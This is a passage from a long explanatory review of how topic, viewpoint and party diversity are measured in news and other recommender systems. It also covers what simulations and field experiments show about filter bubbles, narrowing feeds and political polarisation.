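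Critical theories prioritise marginalised groups. Vrijenhoek and colleagues conclude that these theories too call for low fragmentation, because society as a whole should notice imbalances of power. But Helberger points out that a bubble can help marginalised people join forces and find the courage to speak out, so a critical theorist might also want some separation. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* objects that research on news recommenders relies too heavily on liberal and deliberative theories, which seek rational ways to resolve political conflict. It argues for including agonism, which treats conflict as a permanent and legitimate part of politics.

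Public broadcasters have traditionally aimed to give each person a broad range of material and to have audiences share much of it. *Commonality in Recommender Systems* turns that aim into a score, which measures how far a system familiarises a whole population with categories that editors have chosen, such as films from under-represented cultures. A system that shows those films only to people who already like them would score poorly, however varied each person's recommendations are.

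For public debate, the most useful figure is probably how many people particular important stories reach. Even the liberal theories require some of this reach, but they allow low entropy and low overlap in general. The Washington Post's list of shared topics is only a rough substitute, because its topics were chosen by popularity. It included national politics and the war in Gaza, but also cooking, housing and family advice. More than half of the rise in shared consumption remained after Lee and colleagues removed ten political topics. The topics were also less widely shared than the name suggests. The most popular one, Israel and Palestine, reached only 12% of the people in the group without AI answers who opened any article.

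## Why a broad mix of topics can still be one-sided

Suppose a news app spreads a reader's feed evenly over eleven political topics but takes every article from outlets that favour one party. The feed's topic entropy is log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits, the maximum for eleven topics. Its viewpoint entropy, which applies the same formula to party labels, is 0. Another reader sees only articles about immigration, half from outlets that favour one party and half from outlets that favour the other. Her feed has a topic entropy of 0 and a viewpoint entropy of 1 bit.

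The first feed would have the same topic entropy if half its articles came from the other party. The new-topic score doesn't measure viewpoint either. If the first reader has never read about trade, an article giving her own party's view on trade scores 1. Topic scores therefore can't detect an echo chamber. Viewpoint scores come closer, although an echo chamber also depends on whom people trust.

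### Balance within each topic

A single viewpoint score for a whole feed can also mislead:

| Feed | Topic entropy (bits) | Viewpoint entropy, whole feed (bits) | Viewpoint entropy, average within topics (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven topics, all from one party | 3.46 | 0 | 0 |
| Immigration only, half from each side | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten topics, five from the left only and five from the right only | 3.32 | 1 | 0 |
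| Ten topics, each half from the left and half from the right | 3.32 | 1 | 1 |

The last two feeds have identical scores in the first two columns. But someone with the third feed might get only left-wing articles on abortion and only right-wing articles on taxes. The difference between the last two columns is the mutual information between topic and viewpoint, which measures how much knowing an article's topic reduces uncertainty about its viewpoint. In the third feed, the topic completely determines the viewpoint.

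Counting outlets doesn't show whether a feed is one-sided either. Bengani, Stray and Thorburn (2023), in *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?*, distinguish diversity of sources from diversity of topics and viewpoints, and warn that different kinds of diversity can conflict. They cite an audit of Apple News in which three sources, CNN, Fox News and *People*, supplied more than 45% of the stories in the algorithmic "trending" section. Those sources are few, but CNN and Fox News have different political leanings. A feed drawn from thirty outlets that all support one party would still be one-sided.

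### Parties in a newsfeed

The Gini-Simpson index works for parties as well as topics. Vendeville, Giovanidis and colleagues (2022), in *Opening up echo chambers via optimal content recommendation*, used a version that runs from 0, when every post supports one party, to 1, when all parties have equal shares:

party diversity = S/(S − 1) × Σ p(1 − p)

S is the number of parties and p is each party's share of the feed. With five parties, a feed that is 80% one party and 20% another scores 1.25 × 0.32 = 0.40. Entropy also peaks when every party has an equal share, but Vendeville and colleagues preferred this index because a computer can maximise it much more efficiently.

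The measure requires a party label for every post. Vendeville and colleagues used Twitter data from the 2017 French presidential campaign, in which experts had labelled users by the party they supported. They kept 8,277 users and labelled each post with its author's party, whatever the post was about. On average, 73% of the posts in a user's feed came from supporters of the user's own party, and party diversity was 0.38.

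They then modelled what would happen if Twitter inserted posts chosen to increase diversity, which users could pass on to their followers. They report that if inserted posts made up only 2% of each feed, diversity would rise to 0.77 and the share from the user's own party would fall to 50%. However, they compare these modelled figures with starting figures from real feeds. In the model, the own-party share is already 55% before any posts are inserted, because they assume that people repost without regard to party. In their data, about 89% of retweets were between supporters of the same party. The inserted posts may therefore account for a drop of only about 5 percentage points, and the gain in diversity is probably exaggerated too.

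### Measures based on democratic theory

Vrijenhoek and colleagues proposed fragmentation, described in the previous section, as one of five measures for news recommenders. Each requires different data:

| Measure | What it compares | Data it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | A person's recommendations and past reading, by topic and complexity | Topic and complexity of each article, and a reading history |
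| Fragmentation | The stories shown to different people | Articles grouped into stories, and everyone's recommendations |
| Activation | The strength of emotion in recommended and available articles | An emotion score for each article |
| Representation | The opinions in a feed and a target mix of opinions | The opinions in each article and how they relate to one another |
| Alternative voices | How often minority and majority groups appear in the recommendations | The people each article mentions and the groups they belong to |

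Only the last two go beyond topic, story and style. Representation uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so a score of 0 means a perfect match with the target, but the target depends on the theory of democracy. It is the mix of opinions in society under participatory theory, equal shares under deliberative theory, and the inverse of the existing mix under critical theory. Suppose 80% of the available articles on a fuel tax support it and 20% oppose it, and a reader's feed has the same split. The feed scores 0 under participatory theory, 0.22 nats under deliberative theory and 0.83 nats under critical theory. An editor therefore has to choose a theory before using the score to judge whether the feed is balanced.

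The measure also treats all opinions as equally different from each other. If the target includes the far left, a feed that replaces it with the moderate left scores no better than one that replaces it with the far right.

The alternative voices measure takes the share of available minority mentions that reach the feed and divides it by the share of available majority mentions that do. If 10% of minority mentions and 5% of majority mentions reach the feed, the score is 2. A score above 1 therefore means that minority mentions are more likely to reach the feed, although Vrijenhoek and colleagues write at one point that it means more majority voices. The measure counts every mention, so an article that attacks a minority raises the score as much as one that quotes its members.

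### Where viewpoint labels come from

Viewpoint labels are much harder to obtain than topic labels. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) note in *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems* that no off-the-shelf tool reliably identifies the viewpoints in an article. Labelling enough articles by hand is slow and expensive, and non-experts are likely to disagree. Researchers therefore tend to use existing datasets. Of 171 papers from 2022 to 2024 that built and tested a news recommender, 98 used the same Microsoft dataset, MIND. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek conclude that the popular public datasets lack much of the information that theories of diversity require.

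As a shortcut, Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest using the political parties an article mentions. But in the news dataset behind *D-RDW* (2025), 79% of articles named no political entity. Only about 4% mentioned the governing parties, the opposition or both, so a score comparing the two would leave out nearly all the articles. An article can also mention a party to criticise it.

Another approach is to predict each article's stance from its text. *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection* (2025) did this for Korean news and used the predictions to re-rank simulated recommendations with MMR, which penalises repetition. It measured diversity as entropy over progressive, moderate and conservative articles. The study matched stances to these categories by hand for each issue, because supporting a policy may be progressive on one issue and conservative on another.

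The cheapest method gives every article its outlet's political rating. This covers every topic, but it misclassifies a conservative columnist in a liberal newspaper.

### Opposing articles on familiar topics

*Constructing Political Coordinates* (Earl, Ding and colleagues, November 2025) proposes "pointed diversity", in which recommenders seek out articles with opposing views on topics a person already reads about. Such an article gets a new-topic score of 0 because its topic is not new to the reader.

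Earl and colleagues' system estimates the political slant of a person's reading and compares it with that of nine typical groups, such as "solid liberals" and "core conservatives". It then finds the people whose profiles contrast most with that person's and recommends articles that they and others like them chose. The researchers tested it on 1,000 simulated readers whose views were based on an American opinion survey. The articles covered 14 topics, and each had the political rating of its outlet, from −2 for very liberal to 2 for very conservative.

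| Average result | Recommender based on similar readers | Recommender based on opposing readers |
|---|---|---|
| Change in slant within a topic (points) | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| Normalised viewpoint entropy | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Click-through rate | 64% | 41% |

The first row is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance articles would have to move along the scale to turn a reader's past mix on a topic into the recommended mix. Going from only −1 articles to only +1 articles gives a distance of 2 points. This distance differs from entropy much as novelty differs from diversity. If a liberal reader's feed became entirely conservative, its entropy would be 0, but the distance would be large.

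Choosing opposites carelessly can produce a feed like that. A simpler version of the system, which looked for opposites using only people's ratings of articles, recommended 107 technology articles to core conservatives, all from very liberal outlets.

The fall in clicks comes largely from the simulation's assumption that people are less likely to read articles they disagree with, so it doesn't show how real readers would respond. The change in slant is also uncertain for individual readers, because each had only 20 past articles across 14 topics and got ten recommendations. Many comparisons therefore involve one or two articles, and chance alone would produce some change.

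An article from an outlet with opposing politics also doesn't necessarily make an opposing argument. One simulated reader had read about the risks to American troops in Syria in a right-leaning outlet. The system then recommended a left-leaning outlet's article about American companies and Iraqi oil. Both articles have the label "military", but the second contains no counterargument to the first.

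### Letting readers choose topic and stance

In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) tested whether readers would correct a one-sided feed themselves. From September to December 2021, they recruited 102 American voters to use a political news recommender with eleven topics and the same five-point outlet ratings. A questionnaire about each person's views and interests set the starting recommendations. Everyone then voted up or down on 30 articles, which took about an hour, and the system updated after each vote. Half the participants also had two sliders for each topic, one for its share of the recommendations and one for the average political stance of its recommended articles.

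The study measured extremeness as the articles' average distance from 0 on the scale, and viewpoint diversity as normalised entropy over the five ratings. It calculated both for the 200 articles the system ranked highest for each person.

| Change from start to finish | Votes only | Votes and sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Extremeness (0 to 2) | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Viewpoint diversity (0 to 1) | −0.16 | −0.17 |

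Among people with sliders, extremeness fell by about 0.4 for those whose recommendations had started in the middle or top third for extremeness. It rose by 0.15 for those who had started in the bottom third, though this could be due to chance.

Yet the political range of the articles shrank. A feed can become more moderate and less diverse at the same time. For example, a feed split evenly between very liberal and very conservative articles has an extremeness of 2 and a diversity of 0.43, and both scores fall to 0 if centrist articles replace all of them. The sliders don't seem to have caused the loss of diversity, since it was about as large without them. A more likely cause is that the system learned from people's votes.

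The sliders also didn't let people ask for both sides of an issue. Someone who set the stance on abortion to 0 could get a mix of liberal and conservative articles, or only centrist ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their design may leave readers with little diversity on a given topic.

The sample was small, with 51 people in each group and about 17 in each third of a group. The overall difference in extremeness between the groups could be chance (p = 0.10), but the fall in diversity was clear in both groups (p ≤ 0.001). An hour of paid reading may differ from everyday use, and people saw only a fraction of the 200 articles. The study didn't report whether the range of topics changed.

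People also misjudged the political diversity of their own feeds. Those without sliders generally agreed that they had seen diverse political perspectives, but their agreement dropped substantially after they saw a chart of their articles' political leanings.

Commercial platforms have begun to offer similar control over topics. In October 2026, Meta let Facebook users add or remove topics in plain language (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). Someone could add ten topics this way and still see only one party's view of each. Trattner (2026) points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that Meta combines these requests with its existing signals. He adds that showing such controls work as promised wouldn't show that they reduce polarisation.

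### In defence of topic breadth

A broad mix of topics may still help people connect across party lines, especially if some topics aren't political. Supporters of opposing parties can follow the same football club or swap advice about growing tomatoes, and get to know each other as something other than opponents. Common subjects also give them shared knowledge. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek cite the argument that a mix of political and non-political content gives people a fuller picture of society. Vrijenhoek and colleagues write that, in participatory theory, recommenders should focus on politics but also include other material that appeals to a wide public.

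Some evidence suggests that people encounter politics in non-political spaces. *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021) estimated that 49% of political discussion on Reddit takes place in communities that aren't explicitly political. Political comments there were more toxic than other comments, but much less toxic than comments in political communities. The study also cites a 2009 survey by Wojcieszak and Mutz, which suggests that most people encounter political content online in hobby and leisure groups.

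People choose which communities to join, and those who discuss politics in a gardening group may be calmer to begin with, so this evidence doesn't show that a shared hobby makes people more civil. The Reddit study cites research suggesting that a shared non-political identity may fail to offset hostility between parties, and might even increase it. Seeing a recommendation also differs from joining a discussion, because a news app that adds a gardening article to someone's feed doesn't introduce them to a gardener from the other party.

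The evidence on shared knowledge is more indirect. In the Washington Post's experiment, AI answers helped widely read topics reach more readers, but the experiment didn't measure what people learned or whether this gave supporters of different parties more in common.

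## Simulations of long-run narrowing and polarisation

The experiments on WeChat and Spotify each lasted about two weeks, but a recommender could take months or years to narrow a feed. Researchers study these longer periods with simulations, which usually repeat four steps:

1. The recommender shows each simulated user a list of items.
2. Each user picks some of them, following a rule that the researchers have written.
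3. The program adds the picks to the user's history. In some models, the picks also change the user's tastes.
4. The researchers retrain the recommender on the longer histories, record a score such as topic entropy or the number of new items, and start the next round.

This loop can narrow a feed even if tastes never change. Suppose a feed is half football and half politics, and a reader always opens 60% of the football articles she sees and 40% of the politics articles. Football makes up 60% of her clicks. If the app matches each new feed to the mix of her last clicks, football makes up 69% of her clicks in the next round, and each round multiplies the ratio of football to politics in the feed by 1.5. After five rounds the feed is 88% football and its entropy has fallen from 1 bit to 0.52 bits. After ten rounds it is 98% football, with an entropy of 0.12 bits.

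The collapse stops if the app always divides a fifth of the feed evenly between the two topics. The feed then settles at 76% football, with a topic entropy of 0.79 bits.

Simulations are popular partly because controlled experiments on real platforms are difficult. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, note that these experiments require direct access to a platform's users and recommender, which outsiders rarely get. People in the control group also respond to choices made by people in the treatment group, so the two groups are never fully separate. A simulation can run the same users with and without a recommender, but its results follow from its assumptions and may not match what happens on a real platform.

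### Narrowing in films and news

*Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (Noordeh, Levin and colleagues, 2020) simulated film viewers using MovieLens ratings. In each of 40 rounds, the system recommended 100 new films to each viewer, who watched all of them and gave exactly the ratings the system had predicted. Diversity was the average distance between films across 1,128 tags, such as "futuristic" and "humorous", which is a form of intra-list distance, not entropy.

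Average diversity was 6.75 before the simulation and 6.30 by round 10, a fall of 7%. By round 40 the fall was 15 standard errors, which indicates how certain it was. If the standard error was still about 0.06, diversity had fallen by roughly 0.9, or 13%.

The starting data contained about 94 ratings per person, so the system's own predictions made up more than half of a typical person's record after one round and 98% after 40 rounds. Nobody could dislike a recommendation or find films elsewhere. The study also had no comparison group that watched random or popular films, so it can't separate the effect of personalisation from the effect of watching 4,000 of the catalogue's 13,176 films.

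Noordeh and colleagues also tried to widen one user's recommendations by changing only that user's ratings, for example by adding high ratings for random films. None of their attempts raised diversity significantly. They conclude that escaping narrow recommendations this way is infeasible, although their failed attempts don't prove that no set of ratings would work.

Sonoda, Toriumi and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis and Modeling of Behavioral Changes in a News Service*, began with real readers of the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei, whose site had no personalised recommendations. They followed 1,037 people who had joined in May 2017 and grouped articles by how many readers they shared. The average entropy of people's reading fell from 0.718 in early June to 0.619 in mid-July, although it rose for 355 readers. If Nikkei had introduced a recommender in June, it might have blamed the recommender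 for a decline that would have happened anyway. Some of the fall may be small-sample bias, because Sonoda and colleagues don't report adjusting for how many articles each person read.

They then simulated 45 days of reading. Each article strengthened a reader's interest in its topics, with extra weight for topics the reader already liked more than average. Entropy started at 3.63 in every version.

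| What simulated readers could choose from | Entropy after 45 days |
|---|---|
| Recommendations similar to their past reading | 1.21 |
| No recommender, mostly articles that suit their tastes | 1.50 |
| No recommender, all 5,000 of the day's articles | 2.54 |
| Recommendations from similar readers (collaborative filtering) | 2.80 |

Entropy fell in every version because the rule for updating tastes strengthened people's favourite topics whatever they saw. Collaborative filtering slowed the fall, probably because similar readers still differ in some of their interests. It ended with an entropy of 2.80, compared with only 1.50 for readers who went straight to their favourite sections, but their reading was already closely tailored to them. Compared with readers who chose from everything, collaborative filtering raised final entropy only from 2.54 to 2.80.

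Sonoda and colleagues count the falling entropy as support for their model, but any model with self-reinforcing tastes could produce a fall. Entropy fell by 14% among the real readers and by 30% to 59% in the two versions of the model without a recommender. The simulated tastes may therefore change too easily, although the two entropy scores use different categories and aren't directly comparable.

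### Faster discovery

De Marzo, Gravino and Loreto (2023), in *Recommender systems may enhance the discovery of novelties*, reached a more optimistic result by counting new items. In their model, listeners draw songs from an urn. Each play makes the same song more likely to come up again, by an amount ρ. The first play of a song also adds ν + 1 songs that the listener had not considered before, much as discovering one band can lead to others. The number of different songs a listener has heard after t plays grows roughly as

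different songs ∝ t^β

For a listener with no recommender, β = ν/ρ, provided ν is smaller than ρ. For a listener who gets recommendations based on what similar listeners play, β = ν/ρ + 1/2, up to a maximum of 1. If ν/ρ is 0.3, doubling the number of plays increases the number of different songs heard by 23% without recommendations and by 74% with them.

Recommendations speed up discovery in this model because they make one person's discoveries available to others. Simulations with 128 listeners confirmed this, though the gain was smaller than the formula predicts when habits were very strong. Discovery was also faster when De Marzo and colleagues used the similarities between 128 real users of the music site Last.fm, but the listening was still simulated.

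The lone listener is a weak baseline, because real people without a recommender still find music through friends, radio and charts. The model also counts new songs rather than new topics.

With the same β, recommending what similar people played eventually made everyone's listening alike, whereas matrix factorisation, which summarises everyone's ratings with a few hidden factors, split listeners into separate groups. De Marzo and colleagues call this split "opinion polarisation", but the model contains only songs.

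Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, also found that the effects depend on the type of recommender. They simulated two years of shopping by 2,191 people, based on real Amazon purchases, retraining the recommenders every month and varying how often people followed recommendations, from never to always. As people followed recommendations more, they divided their own purchases more evenly, with the Gini coefficient of individual purchases falling by 11% to 35% depending on the recommender. Across all shoppers, however, most recommenders concentrated purchases on fewer products. Similarity between shoppers rose by as much as 110% with LightGCN and fell by as much as 33% with NeuMF.

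The apparent gain in individual diversity is partly a result of the measure, because the Gini coefficient ignores how many different products a person buys. When people always followed LightGCN, it recommended only the 20 most popular items, but anyone who bought those in equal amounts would still score as diverse.

### Language models as shoppers

Newer simulations use language models to play the users. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test generative recommenders. These represent each product as a short sequence of codes, from broad to specific, and generate the codes one at a time, as a language model generates words. Conventional recommenders instead score each product separately.

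The simulation had 4,905 shoppers for office products and 19,412 for toys, each with a profile based on a real person's purchases. In each of 15 rounds, each shopper saw five products and chose one, and then the researchers retrained the recommender. The language model revised the profiles every five rounds.

Category entropy fell in most of the tests, and at first it fell fastest with the two conventional systems. The table shows two other scores from the final round, overlap and the Gini coefficient. Overlap is the number of products that two people's lists share, divided by the number of different products across both lists. Two lists of five with two products in common score 2/8 = 0.25. The Gini coefficient is higher when a few products get most of the exposure.

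| Recommender | Overlap, office products | Overlap, toys | Gini coefficient, toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec (conventional) | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec (conventional) | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.760 |
| TIGER (generative) | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.970 |
| OneRec (generative) | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.916 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders generally narrow exposure less than conventional ones. The results for office products support this, but the results for toys are mixed. For toys, OneRec ended with the highest overlap, and both generative systems concentrated exposure more than the conventional ones, although they had also started more concentrated. However, OneRec's entropy over the finest toy categories stayed about 50% above its first-round level.

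The generative systems also came to use a narrower range of item codes. When TIGER recommended office products, the entropy of the first and broadest code fell by 54%, but that of the last code by only 13%. The ten most common first codes' share of recommendations grew from 27% to 87%. The recommendations therefore came from fewer broad groups but stayed fairly varied within them, much like the videos on the Chinese app that Sukiennik and colleagues studied.

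Yang and colleagues ran each setting only once and did not check the simulated shoppers against real customers' behaviour. Every shopper also had to choose one of the five products, so nobody could search for something else or leave.

### Polarisation among rational users

Some simulations give users opinions as well as tastes. Belkin and Madsen (2025), in *Recommender Systems Issue Polarization in Social Networks*, simulated users who revise their opinions by Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a belief in light of evidence. Personalised recommendations slightly increased polarisation even among these users, so polarisation doesn't require bad reasoning. The effect was statistically significant, but researchers can make even a tiny difference significant by adding more runs of a simulation.

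Belkin and Madsen then added users who seek novelty. This did not significantly reduce polarisation, possibly because new material can still support what a user already believes. The result led Belkin and Madsen to doubt remedies meant to break up personalised bubbles.

### When creators adapt to their audience

Most simulations keep the items fixed, but people who make videos or write posts take account of what their audience likes. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) models changes in both users' tastes and creators' styles, representing each taste and each style as an arrow. A user likes creators whose arrows are less than 90° from the user's own and dislikes those whose arrows are further away.

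Suppose a football creator points at 0° and a cookery creator at 60°, and each has two fans pointing the same way. If the system shows the fans only their own creator, nobody moves. If it mixes the audiences, the following happens:

1. Each creator reaches one football fan and one cookery fan.
2. Both audiences have an average direction of 30°, so both creators move towards it. At the rate Lin and colleagues used in most of their simulations, the football creator moves to 2.3° and the cookery creator to 57.7°.
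3. The two fans who saw the other creator like the content well enough to move about 2.4° towards it.
4. The creators are now 55° apart instead of 60°. If the system keeps mixing the audiences, creators and fans all end up pointing in nearly the same direction.
5. A user at 120° would dislike the football creator. Each would move away from the other, until they pointed in opposite directions.

Lin and colleagues proved that this process ends in either one cluster or two opposite clusters from almost any starting point. The proof assumes that every creator always has at least some minimum chance of being recommended to every user, and that there is a limit on how fast users and creators change. Two opposite clusters are stable because users move towards creators on their own side and away from those on the other. From almost any other arrangement, some sequence of recommendations leads to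 one of these outcomes, and because each recommendation has a minimum chance of occurring, such a sequence eventually occurs. The proof doesn't establish how long this takes.

This result is a problem for two common ways of increasing diversity. One is to show people some random content. In the football-and-politics feed, a fixed share of evenly split content kept the feed from collapsing. But when creators adapt, random content lets every creator reach every user, which is the condition that leads to polarisation. The other is a re-ranking bonus for items unlike those a person has recently seen. The bonus doesn't prevent polarisation either, and in tests that started from MovieLens data, a larger bonus made it worse.

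The average distance between creators rose in those tests, so a platform tracking only that score would have reported success. Like intra-list distance, this average can be high even when there are only two opposing groups.

Limiting each user to the creators who match best worked better. Lin and colleagues simulated 50 creators and 100 users for 1,000 rounds:

| Creators each user could see | Variety of each user's recommendations | Polarisation of creators |
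|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Best 25 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Best 10 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Best 1 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

A polarisation score of 1 means that all creators point in the same direction or in opposite directions. Fifty randomly placed creators would score about 0.27, so the strictest limit kept creators as different from one another as they were at the start. It did this by giving every user a single kind of content, which protects aggregate diversity but reduces individual diversity. The 0.42 in the first row isn't very desirable either, because by then there are two opposite camps, and the variety comes from the roughly 12% of recommendations that show users the camp they dislike.

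The result depends on the assumptions that users' tastes can change completely and that disliked content pushes users away. When Lin and colleagues kept part of each user's taste fixed, creators stayed more varied. They suggest this may be why real platforms are less polarised than the theorem implies. The creators in their model also never look for a neglected audience, as a real creator facing many similar rivals might.

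### Segregation before polarisation

*Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) models 500 social media users who can change both their opinions and whom they follow. Opinions start evenly spread between −1 and 1. In each round, a user reads ten recommended posts and posts from about 15 accounts she follows. She ignores any post more than 0.45 from her own opinion and moves her opinion towards the average of the rest. She may also unfollow an account she disagrees with and follow one whose recommended post she agrees with.

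Zhao and colleagues compared two ways of recommending posts, one based on how similar the posts' opinions are to the user's and the other on how many connections the posting account shares with the user. When opinions and connections changed at similar rates, recommending similar opinions tended to sort people into like-minded networks before their opinions moved apart. With recommendations based on shared connections, opinions more often moved apart first. A survey of opinions could therefore show little polarisation in a network that has already split.

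If users never reposted, nearly all the simulations in which the network split early ended in consensus. With reposting, many of them ended with two or more opposing groups. One reason may be that an account a user agrees with can repost something she disagrees with, which gives her a reason to unfollow it. In these simulations, users swapped one account for another 34% more often with reposting.

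Zhao and colleagues suggest that platforms should change their approach as a debate develops. Early on, platforms would make reposts less visible and recommend varied posts that are still close enough to a user's opinion to influence her. Once networks have become hard to change, platforms would recommend accounts based on shared connections. No platform has tested this plan, and the researchers call for empirical studies to check the model first.

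### Why the models disagree

| Simulation | How tastes or opinions change | What users can see | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noordeh and colleagues | Ratings always match the system's predictions | Fixed set of films | The same users beforehand |
| Sonoda and colleagues | Favourite topics get stronger | New articles every day | Readers without a recommender |
| De Marzo and colleagues | Repeated plays strengthen habits | More songs after each discovery | A lone listener |
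| Yang and colleagues | A language model revises each profile | Fixed set of products | Other recommenders |
| Lin and colleagues | Towards liked content, away from disliked | Creators who adapt | Other ways of selecting creators |
| Zhao and colleagues | Towards posts within a tolerance | Posts by other users | Other recommenders |

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. In the film study, every recommended film was new to the person, so the discovery rate was at its maximum even as diversity fell. Given the same viewing records, De Marzo and colleagues would have reported a success, while Noordeh and colleagues would have reported a filter bubble.

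The models also make different assumptions about how people behave. In Lin and colleagues' model, an opposing post drives users further away, but in Zhao and colleagues' model, users ignore it if it falls outside their tolerance. Experiments that change what people see and then measure their attitudes can help show which assumption is more realistic.

A platform could test whether feeds change tastes by giving one group a personalised feed and another an unpersonalised one for a year, then showing both groups the same random items for a week. If the groups still clicked on different things, the feeds would probably have changed their tastes. The two-week podcast experiment on Spotify was too short to answer this question.

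A platform could test Lin and colleagues' creator model by showing randomly chosen creators to more people outside their usual audience and labelling what they published over the following months. The model predicts that these creators would become more alike than those who kept their usual audience. To test whether networks split before opinions do, researchers would need dated records of who followed and unfollowed whom, and repeated surveys of the same people.

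Ideally, these experiments would keep the groups separate by assigning whole communities with little contact between them and training a different recommender for each group.

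## Experiments on whether changed exposure reduces polarisation

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly gave some people a feed with more new topics or higher topic entropy and then measured their political attitudes. The NU.nl, WeChat, Spotify and RED-REC experiments come close, but none measured political attitudes. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether seeing a wider range of topics makes people more or less polarised.

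Researchers have instead varied the viewpoints, sources or tone of what people see:

| What the researchers varied | Setting | People | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning of articles | Swiss news app | 151 | Five weeks |
| Political leaning of articles | Migration news in Germany and the US | 3,092 | One session |
| Political leaning of videos | Copy of YouTube | 8,883 | About 23 minutes |
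| Parties in the news | German news app | 143 | A state election campaign |
| Minority voices and emotional language | Dutch news app | 715 | One session |
| Political leaning of sources | Facebook | 23,377 | Three months |
| Hostile tone | X | 1,256 | One week |
| Personalised or chronological feed | X | 4,965 | Seven weeks |
| Tone, viewpoints or news, depending on the group | Facebook, Reddit and X | 9,386 | Up to six months |

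Many of these experiments measure affective polarisation with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The score is the gap between the ratings. *Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test* (Ludwig, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reported an average gap of 50 degrees among 1,306 Americans, with a standard deviation of 40. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations would therefore be about 1.2 degrees.

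### News recommenders

For *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy* (2022), Heitz, Lischka and colleagues built an app that showed articles from six Swiss news outlets without naming the outlet. They used a questionnaire to place each user on two political scales, left to right and conservative to liberal. An article's position was the average position of the users who read it, with extra weight for those who liked it. For five weeks, 28 people got articles from across the political spectrum, 35 got articles that matched their own position and 88 got the newest articles first.

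Afterwards, participants rated the statement "I can relate to opinions that differ from my own political views" on a five-point scale. Heitz and colleagues concluded that diverse recommendations are related to greater tolerance, especially among conservatives. The effect looks large, accounting for about 10% of the variation in answers that the other variables left unexplained.

But the analysis lets the effect vary with a person's politics, and its main estimate, a rise of 1.4 points, applies only to someone at the conservative end of the scale. The same figures imply no change for someone slightly left of centre and a fall of 1.1 points for someone at the liberal end. The diverse feed may therefore have made conservatives more tolerant and liberals less so.

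The sample is too small to settle this. A comparison of 28 people with 88 can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.6 standard deviations, which are far bigger than those in the larger experiments below. Heitz and colleagues also analysed only the 151 most active of 265 recruits, and they did not ask the tolerance question beforehand. The three groups didn't perceive any difference in how diverse their news was.

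*Deliberative Diversity for News Recommendations* (Heitz, Lischka and colleagues, 2023) describes the team's next experiment, which took place during a state election campaign in Lower Saxony, Germany. The app showed 65 people the news as published and gave 78 people more news about small parties. A conference poster on the experiment, *When Recommender Systems Select Political News* (Lischka, Heitz and colleagues, 2023), reports that the second group read more about several small parties and knew more about some of them. Party preferences did not differ between the groups. The number of people who voted for the Social Democrats did differ, but party preferences, not the app, explained the difference.

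Heitz and colleagues also found that reading intensively about a party can change the direction of readers' attitudes towards its issues. However, readers chose how much to read, so those whose views were already changing may have read more.

*It ain't easy* (Mattis, Masur and colleagues, 2024) tested two of the measures that Vrijenhoek and colleagues derived from democratic theory. In an experimental news app, 715 people in the Netherlands read articles about a proposed transgender law. The articles varied in their level of emotionally activating language (low or high) and of alternative voices (low, medium or high). Afterwards, people reported whether they supported the policy, whether they would tolerate the outcome, how tolerant they were of other groups and whether they would take part in politics. The diversity of the articles had very small effects at best, and extreme diversification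 may have made readers less satisfied.

*Experimenting with Choice Architectures to Enhance News Diversification* (Snurb, 2024), a blog report of a conference talk on the experiment, gives two possible reasons. One session may be too short, and positive effects on some people may have cancelled out negative effects on others. The Swiss figures show how this could happen.

### Like-minded and balanced recommendations

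Ludwig and colleagues also held the topic constant, using only articles about migration. In each of five rounds, participants in Germany and the United States chose one of six articles to read. One group got articles that people with similar politics had rated highly. A second, "balanced" group got half its articles from that pool and half from articles that people with other politics had rated highly. A third group got random articles.

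Participants answered twelve questions about migration, and their ideological polarisation was scored from 0 to 3 by how far their answers were from the middle. For people in the political centre, the like-minded feed raised this score by about 0.13 in Germany and 0.14 in the US (both about 0.2 standard deviations), compared with random articles. The estimated effect was close to zero for people with the most extreme politics, but the difference between moderates and others was not statistically significant. The like-minded feed had no significant effect on affective polarisation in either country.

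The balanced feed did not change ideological polarisation, but in Germany it lowered affective polarisation by about 5.5 degrees among people in the centre. The US estimates were in the same direction, though not significant.

The reading records don't support attributing the German result to opposing views. Left-wing Germans with the balanced feed read an average of 2.82 articles that like-minded people had rated highly, compared with 2.84 with the like-minded feed and 1.22 with random articles. Only right-wing participants read a clearly different mix with the balanced feed than with the like-minded one. The balanced feed may have helped partly because other readers had liked its articles, whereas nobody had screened the random ones.

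For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube and used it to run three experiments, one on gun control and two on the minimum wage. After a first video, participants chose up to four more, each from a set of four recommendations. In the slanted version, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the previous video, compared with two in the balanced version.

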